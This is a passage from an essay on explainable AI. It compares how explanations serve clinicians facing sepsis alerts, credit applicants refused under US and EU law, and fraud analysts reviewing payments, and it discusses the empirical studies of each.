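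Most of these facts are not about the inside of the model. The purposes of the explanations still need a justification. Federal regulators measure how often hospitals complete the protocol, and the Duke team adopted that measure as its goal. If compliance were the only purpose, explanations would not have to help doctors recognise when a flagged patient does not have sepsis. Four out of five red alerts are wrong, so the theory should include that purpose too, for the patients' sake.

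### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call explanations like the Model Facts sheet "institutional explanations". These give medical staff reasons to rely on a system in their own setting. They cover what the designers were trying to achieve, how clinicians took part, how the designers measured accuracy, and when the system is due for another check. Theunissen and Browning offer them as an alternative both to the view that doctors need reasons for each prediction and to the philosopher Alex John London's view that careful proof of accuracy is enough.

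Theunissen and Browning's main example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Doctors thought this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner and more aggressively, but a doctor could still have misread it and sent an asthmatic patient home. Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of features wouldn't have helped, because it would have included asthma but not the extra care, which isn't a single input. The doctors needed to know that each prediction was based on the patient receiving the care that is usual for someone like them. Theunissen and Browning are right about that, but the list would have been of some use, since a doctor who saw asthma listed as lowering the risk would at least have known what to ask about.

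Missed patients are a stronger argument for institutional explanations. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells its own sepsis model. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent test found a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a positive predictive value of 12 per cent. The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Reasons attached to each alert could help a doctor with the false alerts but not with the missed patients, because nobody receives an alert about them. Only a test of the whole system can show how many patients it misses.

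The facts in an institutional explanation also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an Epic model that predicted which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and relying on the model without a new test was no longer reasonable. The facts can also stop applying when a model moves to another hospital. According to its Model Facts sheet, other hospitals should test Sepsis Watch on their own data before using it. Researchers have since evaluated it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, another hospital system.

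Patients have an interest in these facts too. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose doctors pressed her to accept another round of chemotherapy because a model had predicted that the treatment would make her cancer less likely to return. They could not tell her how its developers had trained the model, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. She therefore could not judge how far to trust the predicted benefit when weighing it against the misery of the treatment.

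But an institutional explanation is the same for every patient. If five patients have red cards and only one will develop sepsis, the doctor can learn from it to expect four false alerts, but not which four. Theunissen and Browning hold that reasons for individual predictions can be useful, but only once doctors have grounds to trust the institution behind the system. They argue from examples rather than from an experiment, though the Duke interviews partly fit their view. The nurses had received data on the programme's success and trusted the model more than the doctors did. Several doctors asked for similar feedback, including the cases they had missed and the model had caught.

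### Trying out other designs

If reasons for individual predictions help clinicians pick out the true cases, clinicians who see them should make different decisions. Zhang and colleagues first asked six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model why they ignored it. They said it was late, inaccurate and unexplained, and didn't help them decide what to do next. One emergency doctor said that if the department followed the model, it would diagnose sepsis three or four hours later than it already did. The software listed how much each factor had contributed to the score, but the list was so deep in the menus that only one of the six knew about it.

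Zhang and colleagues then built a prototype called SepsisLab. It predicts a patient's risk over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the prediction is. It also recommends up to five laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. Before ordering a test, the doctor can see how each possible result might change the prediction. Six clinicians who tried it liked it and wanted to use it in their work. This evidence is encouraging but weak because it concerns their opinions of a prototype, not their diagnoses.

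The recommended tests give doctors something to do, which a bare risk score does not. But the test that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the most useful, because a test helps only if its result could change the decision, as with the card company's flags. A doctor who treats anyone whose risk is above 30 per cent gains nothing from a test that narrows the estimate from 50–90 per cent to 65–75 per cent. A test that could lower another patient's estimate from 35 per cent to 20 per cent is more useful.

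Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied treatment in intensive care, where the argument from standard treatment is much weaker because doctors differ widely over how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis and when to start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of both. They showed 24 intensive care clinicians four real cases, choosing moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done.

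Each participant decided one case without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a chart of feature scores added, and one with a chart that compared five possible treatments. Participants rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature scores than with the text alone. The recommendation also raised their confidence by 1.08 points more when it included the scores. But they chose the same treatment as the model about 42 per cent of the time with any version of the recommendation, compared with 33 per cent without one.

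The participants' comments help to explain this. Seven ignored the model throughout. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but postponing the vasopressor. Three either followed a recommendation completely or rejected it, and two always accepted at least part of it. Eleven said they would gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help. Several wanted an institutional explanation, namely proof that the model improved outcomes, before they would trust it at all.

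The study can't show whether the explanations improved decisions, because nobody knows the right treatment for these patients. Participants also saw the four versions in a fixed order, so growing familiarity may account for some of the higher ratings. The feature scores explained only how the model had grouped similar patients, not why it preferred one treatment for the group. One participant could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the recommendation. The chart of alternatives suits the decision better, since doctors in intensive care have to compare treatments. A theory for sepsis alerts in the emergency department would therefore need substantial changes before it applied to sepsis treatment in intensive care.

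### When the recommendation is wrong

The best comparison for a task with right answers comes from cancer care. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested CORONET, a tool that advises whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. They propose a framework for judging explanations by their use in practice. Researchers first check whether people can easily interpret the output, then whether they understand the model, trust it and feel satisfied with it, and finally whether they would use it at work. To detect misplaced trust, researchers also time people's decisions and compare them with the recommendation and the correct answer.

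In the experiment, 23 healthcare professionals decided ten invented cases. They saw a score and a recommendation for every case, and for the last five they also saw a chart of feature scores and a plot that showed where the patient fell among earlier patients. The explanations did not significantly change average trust, satisfaction or understanding, although 52 per cent of participants found the tool more helpful when they felt unsure.

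Each set contained one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. Of the 23 participants, 15 followed this advice when they saw only the score, and 11 did when they also saw the explanation. The two patients had different problems, so this drop is not good evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance. When the recommendation was correct, almost nine out of ten decisions were right.

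Wysocki and colleagues also found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks. Participants who agreed with the tool took a median of 48 seconds per case without an explanation and 38 seconds with one. Those who disagreed took 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, though that difference was not statistically significant. The explanation may have reassured people who already agreed. But it always came in the second half, so they may instead have been faster because they had had some practice or were losing interest.

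These results are a reason for caution about a more recent proposal. Based on interviews with six home-care nursing staff and six AI experts, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Leveraging Generative AI for Human Understanding* that language models explain to practitioners why a recommendation makes sense, and that plausibility in context should sometimes come before strict faithfulness to the model. A fluent explanation of why a patient can safely go home would be dangerous if the patient should stay in hospital.

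Both patients for whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharge needed admission because of their cancer treatment, but CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19. The feature chart could not show this limit because it includes only factors that the model uses. With a sentence about the tool's scope, like the warnings on Duke's Model Facts sheet, participants would have known what to check for themselves. Wysocki and colleagues did not compare the chart with such a sentence.

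## Refusing credit

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, to make American lenders give reasons when they refuse an application. The Senate committee behind the amendment thought that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and be able to correct a lender's mistakes. A theory of explanation for consumer credit can therefore start from three purposes that the law recognises: detecting discrimination, correcting errors and learning how to qualify.

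### What American law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses must state its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that bars lenders from citing only their internal standards or too low a credit score.

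The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation, and its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car lowered the score, the letter has to mention it, even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. The reasons must therefore be faithful to the scoring, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The letter can give "length of residence" as a reason, even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

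Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. Suppose Rosa, whom the first bank turned down, applies to a second lender that adds up points for three factors and requires a total of 95.

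| Factor | Rosa's points | Average, applicants who just passed | Rosa's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Rosa's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments relative to income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 22 | 7 | 36 | 21 |
| Recent applications for credit | 30 | 41 | 11 | 43 | 13 |
| Total | 65 | 98 | 33 | 117 | 52 |

If the lender reports the two largest shortfalls, the first method gives her debts and recent applications as the reasons, while the second gives her employment and debts, even though the model and applicant are the same.

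Whoever uses feature attribution still has to choose a comparison group. For a score that just adds up points, SHAP's value for each factor is the applicant's points minus the average in a reference group. If that group is all applicants, the values are minus 18, minus 21 and minus 13, exactly as in the last column of the table. Rosa would probably learn more from the comparison with people who just passed, since she wants to become one of them, but an auditor might prefer the comparison with everyone.

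As lenders adopted more complicated models, some wondered whether they still had to give specific reasons when they could not easily identify them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that they must, however complex the model. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that using the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms is sufficient only if the reasons given are specific and are the principal ones. For example, a lender whose model penalised Rosa for using payday loans could not tick "income insufficient" just because it was the nearest item on the list.

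The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and the regulation require them. But applicants no longer have an explicit official statement that this duty applies to opaque models, and would have to argue this from the general rule.

### The European right to an explanation

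In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. But the score the agency sent her showed very good credit. The agency also told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

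The Austrian court handling the dispute appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

The Court of Justice reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used. If the real assessment differed from the score it sent her, it must explain the difference. It has this duty even if the calculation is complex. The CFPB had taken a similar position in its withdrawn circular.

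The judgment also allows the Austrian court to accept as sufficient an explanation that tells CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use that term or establish that one would be enough in every case.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The judgment rules out Austria's law, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

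The GDPR's right doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, but the EU's AI Act covers some of them. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classifies scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so a loan officer's signature on the refusal would not by itself remove this right.

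Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The right is in a different chapter of the Act, but the proposal would also postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk. People could then dispute whether the right has any effect before that article applies.

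### Contesting the refusal

The first bank refused Rosa because its records showed debt payments of $900 a month, or 36 per cent of her income, and its model's limit is 30 per cent. The bank could explain the refusal in any of three forms.

| Form | What Rosa might read |
|---|---|
| List of reasons | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
| Feature attribution | Debt payments: −14 points; income: −6; years in present job: +3 |
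| Counterfactual | We would have approved the loan if your debt payments had been $750 a month or less |

Suppose the $900 includes $200 for a car loan that Rosa has already paid off. Her actual payments are $700, or 28 per cent of her income, so the bank should have approved her. The list of reasons and the attribution both direct her to the right part of her file, but she can't tell from the attribution how many points a $200 mistake is worth. The counterfactual gives her the strongest case, because it shows that correcting the mistake would reverse the decision.

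She still has to notice the mistake, and none of the three explanations includes the $900 figure that would reveal it. The most useful addition is a copy of the data the bank used. European law treats access to that data as a separate right. In the United States, an applicant can get a free copy of a credit report that contributed to a refusal, though the CFPB says that telling applicants about the report doesn't replace giving the specific reasons for the refusal.

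Rosa might also want to challenge the rule itself. If she lives rent-free with her parents, she can afford larger debt payments than most people with her income. A counterfactual takes the 30 per cent limit as given, so it doesn't help her make this argument. She needs to know why the bank uses the limit and whether someone there can make an exception.

### Qualifying next time

If the bank's figures are correct, the counterfactual is the only one of the three explanations that gives Rosa a target, though other targets would have worked equally well, such as $500 more income, or $250 more income and $75 less in debt payments. A program that searches for the smallest change in the numbers can't find the easiest change for Rosa without information about what she can change and how hard each change would be. It may instead recommend ten more years of employment or a lower age. Developers can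 exclude such advice by marking some inputs as fixed, but the bank's data don't show whether Rosa can earn another $500 a month.

Rosa could follow the bank's advice and still be refused. By moving to a better-paid job, she could lose the advantage of two years in her present one, as Buchholz's account of means and ends made clear. The bank may also change its model. If it lowers its limit to 28 per cent during the year Rosa takes to reduce her payments to $750, it will refuse her again. A bank that offers a target should therefore say how long it will honour it.

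Lists of reasons can also mislead people in another way. Suppose the second lender tells Rosa it refused her because of her debts and her recent applications. She works on both until she has as many points for each as the applicants who narrowly passed. This gains her 15 + 11 = 26 points and brings her total to 91, still below 95. Both reasons were accurate, but she had no way of knowing that dealing with them would not be enough.

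It also matters whether a factor affects repayment or is merely correlated with it, as recent applications for credit are. Rosa can improve her score by not applying for credit for six months, but this does nothing for her finances. If many applicants do the same, the factor will stop predicting who repays. Paying off a credit card improves her score and also leaves her more money each month to repay the new loan. A theory of credit explanations therefore has reason to prefer advice that improves the applicant's ability to repay as well as the score. Such advice protects the lender and keeps Rosa from getting a loan she can't afford.

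### Checking for discrimination

Explanations of single decisions are least useful for this purpose. Suppose the first bank's model doesn't use sex as an input, but the bank uses it to refuse many people who have been in their job for less than a year. Women who have returned to work after caring for children are in this position more often than men. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men who would all have repaid their loans, the bank refuses 200 women and 100 men, mostly because they haven't been in their job long enough.

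Each woman receives an accurate letter that mentions "length of employment". A feature attribution gives sex no weight, and a counterfactual in which the applicant is a man leaves the result unchanged. Someone who read any one of these explanations could easily conclude that the model treats women and men alike. An examiner has to compare all 2,000 files to find the pattern, and has to know or estimate each applicant's sex. This is harder because American lenders generally may not ask about sex except on mortgage applications.

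A letter can still help show that a lender treated two people differently. If Rosa's letter gives her debts as the reason for refusal, and she learns that the bank approved a man with the same income, debts and employment, she has grounds to suspect that the stated reason was not the real one. But the bank will not normally tell her about other applicants.

Whether the bank's pattern of refusals is illegal depends on a rule that recently changed. For decades, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate, which lawyers call disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) traces the test to a text first published in 1977. The CFPB has concluded that the Act prohibits only intentional discrimination, and it removed the test from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026.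 *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

Courts may restore the test. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on consumer finance law, housing groups and two companies sued in May 2026 but did not ask the judge to suspend the change, and the parties will be filing arguments until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October. For now, lenders must follow the amended regulation.

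Lenders must still send refusal letters, but a federal examiner who looks only for intentional discrimination has less reason to compare the 2,000 files. A theory of credit explanations with purposes based entirely on current law would have dropped this comparison in July 2026. The women who were refused loans they would have repaid are just as badly off as before, which is a reason to keep the comparison among the theory's purposes. People who think lenders should answer only for what they intend will disagree.

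### Reasons in everyday terms

People usually explain official decisions by what the decision-maker believed and wanted. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that such explanations are often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, even if they leave out most of what happens inside the model. In Rosa's case, the bank could write that its system treats debt payments above 30 per cent of income as a sign that a borrower will struggle, and that hers were 36 per cent.

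Part of Zerilli's argument is that when a machine takes over a human official's job, we should start by holding it to the same standards. When councillors vote to limit the height of buildings, we ask for the two or three considerations that weighed with most of them, not for scans of their brains. Human brains are at least as complicated as neural networks, so it would be odd to demand a full account only of the network.

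Zerilli also defends such explanations on their own merits. They are short enough to understand, and good ones let people predict what the system would do in other cases. Zerilli argues that describing a system as if it had beliefs is worthwhile when this makes its behaviour easier to predict, but does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. Suppose a parole tool gave a prisoner a high risk score because it associated crime with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing. The prisoner could challenge the legality of the score knowing only this.

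This suits the first two of Rosa's purposes. The sentence about the 30 per cent limit is as easy to read as a list of reasons, and it gives a general rule from which she can work out every counterfactual about debts and income. But Zerilli recognises that such explanations fail in some cases, such as when many factors contribute equally to a decision. If twelve factors had each lowered Rosa's score by the same amount, a letter with four reasons would account for only a third of the reduction, and a letter with all twelve would be hard to use. An explanation can also name the wrong factor. If a model uses age and criminal record, both correlated with race, an explanation that cites race is misleading about the model, although Zerilli points out that such an explanation may predict the scores well and reveal something important. Finally, a reason may be clear even though no one knows what to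 make of it, as with the age of a car.

Zerilli assumes that a machine has no hidden motives, so people can take its reasons at face value. That may be true of the model, but the bank writes the refusal letter and can pick the reason least likely to cause a complaint. Zerilli's requirement that explanations predict the system's behaviour provides a check. For a sample of refused applications, an examiner could change the factor given in each letter and run the model again. If the letters list debt as the reason but lowering the debt hardly ever raises the score, the bank's explanations are unreliable.

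### What legal experts thought

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether common XAI methods would satisfy the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. For the questionnaire, participants imagined being a bank's internal legal adviser. The bank's model, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 81.5 per cent of its test cases correctly.

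Each participant assessed explanations for two refused customers, one of whom the model had wrongly classified as high-risk. All nine participants saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole. Each also saw two of three types of explanation for the individual decision: a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one for the actual result and one for the opposite result.

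| Explanation | Participants | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No |
| SHAP, one customer | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The experts found most of the explanations hard to understand, and several doubted that an ordinary customer could follow them. One suspected that a chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from a savings account to a current account would make approval more likely. Another thought DiCE's explanation was "great to make a customer happy" because it showed how to improve an application, but did not see how it could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Experts also disagreed about whether a counterfactual counts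 as an explanation under the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since given some support to the view that it can.

The answers were almost the same whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. This makes sense, since a refused customer doesn't know whether the model was right and needs the explanation partly to find out.

State and colleagues conclude that the methods should be combined with each other and with plain text that gives the bank's reasons. In the interviews, two experts particularly wanted a justification of the decision as well as a description of how the model reached it. One observed that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a customer would want to make. A customer like Rosa who wants to challenge the 30 per cent limit has the same problem.

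The study had so few participants that the numbers in the table are weak evidence of what lawyers in general think. The experts also judged whether customers could use the explanations, but no customers tried them. Much of the field lacks such testing. State and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had tested only 21 per cent of counterfactual methods with people. Researchers could give refused applicants a file with a planted error and count how many find it with each type of explanation. This would measure how useful the information is for contesting a decision. A similar test could measure how many people choose a plan that would get them the loan.

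### What applicants, lenders and regulators need

In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's. Opinions were more divided in the interviews, where one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions". The study had assumed that the bank gave truthful explanations voluntarily, which makes a conflict less visible.

Rosa benefits from precise explanations, but a lender may have good reasons to avoid them. Precise counterfactuals let outsiders reconstruct the model. If Rosa's letter gives a limit of $750 on an income of $2,500, and her neighbour's gives $1,200 on $4,000, a competitor can work out that both limits are 30 per cent of income. Applicants could also use this information to hide their real finances, for instance by moving a debt into a relative's name until the bank has approved the loan. A lender may also have a worse reason to prefer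 a vague letter, which is that applicants would find it harder to dispute.

Regulators have to check the letters against the model and compare how different groups are treated, so they need the model and thousands of confidential files. The solution in the Austrian case works well for them, because the lender can disclose its secrets to an authority without publishing them. It works less well for the 30 per cent limit, because Rosa herself needs to know it.

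A lender has less reason to hide a factor if applicants can improve on it only by becoming safer borrowers. If Rosa reduces her debts, the bank loses nothing by telling her the limit. It has more to lose by revealing that recent applications lower her score, because she can avoid making them without becoming more likely to repay. American law still requires the lender to name such a factor if it was a principal reason for the refusal, although the lender can keep the number of points secret. A lender that worries about gaming therefore has some incentive to build its model from factors it can safely disclose.

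## Reviewing payments for fraud

In the credit study, legal experts judged the explanations, but no customers tried them. Explanations for fraud analysts are easier to test, because online retailers employ people to review suspicious payments and later learn which ones were fraudulent. In two linked experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments with and without explanations, and the researchers drew quite different conclusions from each experiment.

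Both experiments used payments to a large online retailer, whose model gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500, about 82 per cent of the total, and declines those above 617, about 3 per cent. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that special rules flag. They see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, details of the customer's device, and the history of the card or account. They can approve the payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. The retailer wants these decisions to be correct and fast.

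Researchers call an evaluation application-grounded when the people who do a job use the explanations for that job. Most evaluations of XAI instead either calculate a property such as faithfulness or give volunteers a simplified task, such as guessing what a model will predict. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, add that the experiment must isolate the effect of the explanation. They criticise a study in which five anaesthetists tried to anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. But they never saw the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

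### The first experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues avoided this problem in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) by adding information in stages. They gave the analysts 1,300 past payments from the range that the retailer sends for review, about half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details with the score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

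| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

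With the score alone, the analysts were about 15 seconds faster but barely more accurate than chance. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy while keeping most of the gain in speed. However, the improvement in accuracy over the score alone was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as if it were. The drop in accuracy when the score appeared was significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08).

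The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 per cent of their listed inputs, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 24 per cent. LIME included the same input in 90 per cent of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, which makes sense, since a reason that applies to nearly every payment does little to distinguish the fraudulent ones.

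### A more realistic experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the experiment closer to the analysts' normal work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent and let the analysts escalate payments. They increased the number of payments to 500 per condition and added two placebos. One listed randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

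Their other major change was to measure the money lost through wrong decisions. After analysing the data and consulting the analysts, they estimated that a genuine $100 order is worth $400 to the retailer, including $300 of expected future business. Declining it costs $80 on average, because some customers will pay another way and most will come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud. With these estimates, their measure, Percent Dollar Regret, works out as:

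> Share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

They assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, but added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalated payment.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
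| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score saved the analysts 28 seconds per payment, about 22 of them because escalations fell. None of the explanations significantly reduced lost revenue compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, mostly because the analysts took longer over their own decisions. Revenue losses were also similar with real explanations and with placebos.

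The analysts were nevertheless sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by more than ten percentage points. If the researchers had only asked the analysts for their opinions, they would probably have recommended the explanations to the retailer.

Three analysts at one retailer are a small sample for drawing conclusions about fraud review in general, though no others were available for this work. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the delays remained after they allowed for differences between the analysts. They could not rule out that the order of the explanations affected the results, because SHAP came first and the placebos came last, when the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions, although they would at work. According to a summary on the website AIhub, one practical obstacle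 to larger experiments is that analysts have to take time away from their regular jobs to participate.

The estimates of lost revenue are imprecise too. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated 90 per cent confidence intervals of 6.8 to 11.2 per cent for the score alone and 7.8 to 11.6 per cent for SHAP. These intervals are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from the explanations. However, an earlier experiment by Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, also found no significant difference in how well people assessed alerts with and without SHAP. The model's confidence score remained one of their main sources of evidence.

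### Why the conclusion changed

A change in the fraud rate alone can reverse a ranking by accuracy. In the first experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent, but the analysts approved roughly three quarters of those whose details they saw without a score. In the second experiment, only 15 per cent were fraudulent, and they approved 72 per cent. They seem to have followed the habits of their normal work in both, although approving most payments was a bad policy for the first experiment's artificial sample.

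Suppose the analysts had caught frauds and declined genuine payments at the same rates as in the first experiment, but with the normal fraud rate of 15 per cent. Their accuracy would have been 77 per cent with the details only, 72 per cent with the score, and 78 to 80 per cent with explanations. The explanations would then have looked better than the details alone, not worse. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured 76.6 per cent with the details only, which is very close to the calculated figure. But they measured 82 per cent with the score, ten points above the calculated figure, so the fraud rate can't fully explain the results. The analysts may have become used to the score, or it may have been more useful once they could escalate doubtful cases.

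Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every payment in the second experiment would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts under any condition. If fraudulent and genuine orders were equally large, they would also have lost 13 per cent of the possible revenue, more than the analysts did. When the analysts saw the score, their accuracy rose by about six points, but the revenue lost hardly changed. They caught about the same share of frauds as before and declined fewer genuine payments, but declining a genuine payment costs relatively little.

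The choice of comparison matters most for judging the explanations. In the second experiment, SHAP made the analysts 12 seconds faster than they were with the details alone, but 16 seconds slower than they were with the score alone. A company selling explanations could truthfully advertise the 12-second gain, but a retailer that already shows the score needs the comparison with the score alone.

### What the analysts lacked

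A theory of explanation for fraud review could have predicted much of this from the decision analysts face. With the estimated costs, an analyst who can't escalate should decline a payment if the probability of fraud is above about 21 per cent, since 300*p* is then greater than 80(1 − *p*). The analyst therefore needs to infer whether this payment is above or below that level. The most helpful facts would be whether the cardholder placed the order and how often similar orders have been fraudulent.

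If a feature attribution lists a new shipping address in red, the analyst learns that the address raised the payment's fraud score, but not how many genuine customers also use new addresses. The analyst can already see the address on the screen. The retailer sends analysts only the payments its model can't settle, so the attribution also explains a score that is inconclusive.

Hullman and colleagues' result about ideal agents leads to the same prediction. The analysts already had the model's inputs and output, so the explanations could help only by making that information easier to use, for instance by directing attention to six of the 112 facts about each payment. That was a reasonable hope, but the analysts had to read the explanation as well as everything else.

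To test how much information the explanations added, Martin and colleagues trained programs to predict fraud from the same material the analysts had seen under each condition. The programs lost 7.1 per cent of revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1 per cent with SHAP, 10.3 per cent with LIME and 9.7 per cent with no explanation, and the differences were within the margin of error. The programs had only 1,000 payments to learn from, so they could have missed something. But the analysts lost 9.2 per cent with the score alone, about the same as the software, so there may have been little left in the data for a better explanation to reveal.

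Martin and colleagues also gave the programs the score and the explanation without the other details. With TreeInterpreter, the loss was almost unchanged at 7.2 per cent. A screen that showed only six facts might therefore save time without making decisions worse. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts had asked for something similar, an interface that would use the explanations to focus on what mattered. However, they also said that nearly all the facts matter about equally when a payment is genuine, so they might be uncomfortable approving one based on only six.

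They also wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions. The screen could show, for example, that 12 of the last 200 orders with the same warning signs were fraudulent. A rate of 6 per cent would be a good reason to approve the payment. Neither experiment tested an explanation like this. Testing one would be a fairer trial of a domain theory than explaining known results, because the theory would have to predict an improvement over the score alone before anyone had observed it.

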